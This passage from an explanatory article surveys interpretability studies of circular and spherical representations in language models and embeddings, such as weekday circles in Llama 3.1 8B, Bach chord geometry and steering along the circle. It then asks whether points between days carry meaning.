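Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the explanation beyond circles and lines. If the associations among a set of words stay the same under every operation of some group, the theory builds the embedding from that group's irreducible representations. Such representations also appear in toy networks trained on rearrangements. For the twelve months, the group is addition modulo 12, and its irreducible representations are the familiar waves.

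On a small Wikipedia collection of 17 million words, the team predicted the main month coordinates with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means the predicted and actual vectors point the same way. Shuffling the labels lowered this to 0.35. For a new case, the researchers counted which of the 24 major and minor triads (three-note chords) appear close together in 371 Bach chorales. Transposition moves all chords up by the same interval, and inversion exchanges major and minor. Together, these operations form the same group as the rotations and reflections of a regular twelve-sided polygon.

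A table with exactly this symmetry needs only 19 different values, and it reproduced 82 percent of the variation in the real associations. The theory then predicts two interleaved circles, one of major and one of minor chords. The actual chord vectors matched this prediction with an average similarity of 0.98. This number somewhat overstates the match, because the team ignored four simpler irreps that it already knew were weak in the data and rotated the prediction to fit the vectors as closely as possible.

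The third case is the night sky. Other researchers had found that language models arrange stars and other celestial objects on a sphere. If the association between two objects depends only on their distance in the sky, the theory predicts spherical harmonics, which are to a sphere what sines and cosines are to a circle. Storan and colleagues report this pattern in five of seven language models. In embeddings trained on four old astronomy books totaling only 131,000 words, the objects' positions matched the real sky less closely, with an average similarity of 0.55.

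These results weaken irreps as evidence of computation. In a network trained to combine rearrangements, irreps were a clue to the algorithm. The embeddings of Bach's chords show the same structure, although they never learned to transpose or invert anything. A researcher who finds irreps in a language model therefore has to test separately whether the model carries out the group operation.

### What lies between Monday and Tuesday

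Engels and colleagues noted that their circles for the days of the week contained nothing between neighboring days, so the data might be only seven clusters of points. To look for intermediate points, they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In layer 30, the early version lay closer to Sunday and the late version closer to Tuesday. They took this as evidence that the circle can represent time continuously.

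*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence of this kind. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged its layer 28 vectors for each correct answer. They then fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages and moved the model's state along it in 50 steps. On the way from Monday to Thursday, the model's most probable answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Moving the state in a straight line instead made probability jump between days that are not neighbors. In some of their tests, the combined probability of unrelated words also exceeded that of any single relevant answer near the midpoint.

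They also fitted a curve through the model's output probabilities. Steering along the internal curve kept the outputs about 2.7 times closer to this output curve than steering in a straight line did. Working backwards, the team searched for internal states that would produce a smooth sequence of outputs, and these states roughly followed the internal curve. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays, but this is weak evidence about the space between the days, because any two loops that pass through the same seven days in the same order, at roughly equal spacing, have strongly correlated distances.

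Gupta and colleagues think that the smooth outputs are due more to the choice of layer than to the weekday circle. Layer 28 is close to the output, so changing the vector there changes the scores almost directly. Suppose a researcher lowers Monday's score from 4 to 0 while raising Tuesday's from 0 to 4, in four equal steps. If only these two answers are considered, the probability of Tuesday rises from 2 to 12, 50, 88 and 98 percent. The output changes smoothly even though the model has no concept of a time between Monday and Tuesday.

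#### Seven regions of low sensitivity

Gupta and colleagues moved the weekday's vector around the circle at layer 2 in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They measured how much a small change there affected the vector at the end of the sentence in layer 28. Sensitivity was lowest at the seven weekdays and higher between them. The low-sensitivity regions extended inwards and outwards from each day like the spokes of a wheel.

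Earlier studies found that a model's normal internal states tend to lie in such regions, so this pattern suggests seven separate states. Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL showed the same pattern, though in GPT-2 XL it was clearest for movement around the circle. The scores for weekday words explained part of the effect in Llama, but a weaker version remained without them. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably indicate a normal state, so they also looked for inputs that would fill the gaps.

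#### Time of day and uncertainty

Time of day is an obvious candidate for a concept between two days. The researchers tested it with sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}.", using 22 clock times. As Engels and colleagues had found, earlier times moved the vector towards the previous day and later times towards the next. But the shift was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the circle worked like a clock, with each day's average at noon, midnight would be about 26 degrees from that average. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts about as large as those caused by clock times.

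The model represents the hour almost entirely outside the plane of the weekday circle, which contains only 0.2 percent of the variation among clock times. To test whether this small share matters, the team used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the weekday's vector halfway towards a neighboring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A step of the same size along the separate direction from early to late changed it by one to two hours. This is strong evidence that Llama does not use the circle to represent the time of day.

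Points between days could also represent uncertainty about the day. Gupta and colleagues tested sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the odds became more even, the vector moved inwards along one day's spoke but not towards the other day. It was 21 to 27 percent closer to the center for evenly balanced sentences than for sentences that were certain about the day. When the sentence favored the second day, most vectors lay on that day's spoke instead. The average over many such sentences would fall between the two days even if no individual vector did.

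This may also help explain why Wurgaft and colleagues' straight-line steering worked badly. A straight path between distant days passes near the center, where the vector no longer clearly indicates any day. So their advice to steer around the circle can be sound even if the points between days have no meaning of their own.

#### Weekdays in ordinary text

In the last search, the researchers made no assumption about what might fill the gaps. They collected 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used about a third to find the plane of the circle and analyzed the rest. At first the result looked continuous because the vectors for each day were widely scattered, typically 0.65 times the circle's radius from that day's average.

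They then made seven versions of each excerpt that differed only in the final weekday, and subtracted the average of the seven vectors from each one. This removes any shift that the preceding text causes equally in all seven days, but not a rotation around the circle. The scatter fell to 0.23 times the radius and the vectors formed seven separate clusters, so most of the apparent spread had come from the context moving the whole circle.

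This search could miss a representation that combines the day and the time. Llama processes text from left to right, so in a phrase such as "Monday evening", the vector for "Monday" cannot contain anything about the evening. The model could only combine the two at a later word, which these excerpts leave out. The uncertainty test does cover the end of the sentence, but it checks for doubt about the day and not for the time of day. Weekdays are also discrete, so the result may not hold for a continuous concept. Gupta and colleagues suggest testing color next.

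### Three questions behind one picture

A plot of points on a circle leaves open what produced the circle, whether the model calculates with it, and whether the space between the points means anything. The answers vary independently:

| Circle | What produced it | Role in calculation | Space between the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in a toy network trained on addition modulo 113 | The task | The network adds the angles | The task has no numbers in between |
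| Months in word embeddings | Word co-occurrence | None, because the embeddings only store vectors | Other seasonal words can have peaks there |
| Weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B | Probably word co-occurrence | It identifies the named day, but the evidence favors ordinary addition for the sum | No sign that it represents time of day or uncertainty |

Each question needs a different kind of experiment. Changing the text statistics and retraining can identify where a circle comes from, but not whether the model uses it. Replacing one day's point with another's tests whether later layers use the circle, but only at the seven points themselves. To show that the circle is continuous, a researcher has to find ordinary inputs that land between the points, then show that moving a vector there changes the output as expected for the intermediate meaning.

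During training, a model could first form a circle because of word statistics and later learn to use it in a calculation. Researchers could check this with checkpoints of an open model by recording when the month circle appears, when the model learns to count months, and when changing the circle begins to affect its answers. If the circle appears long before the model can count months, the need to count them cannot have produced it. Training on questions about months might still reshape the circle afterwards, and the same checkpoints would show this.
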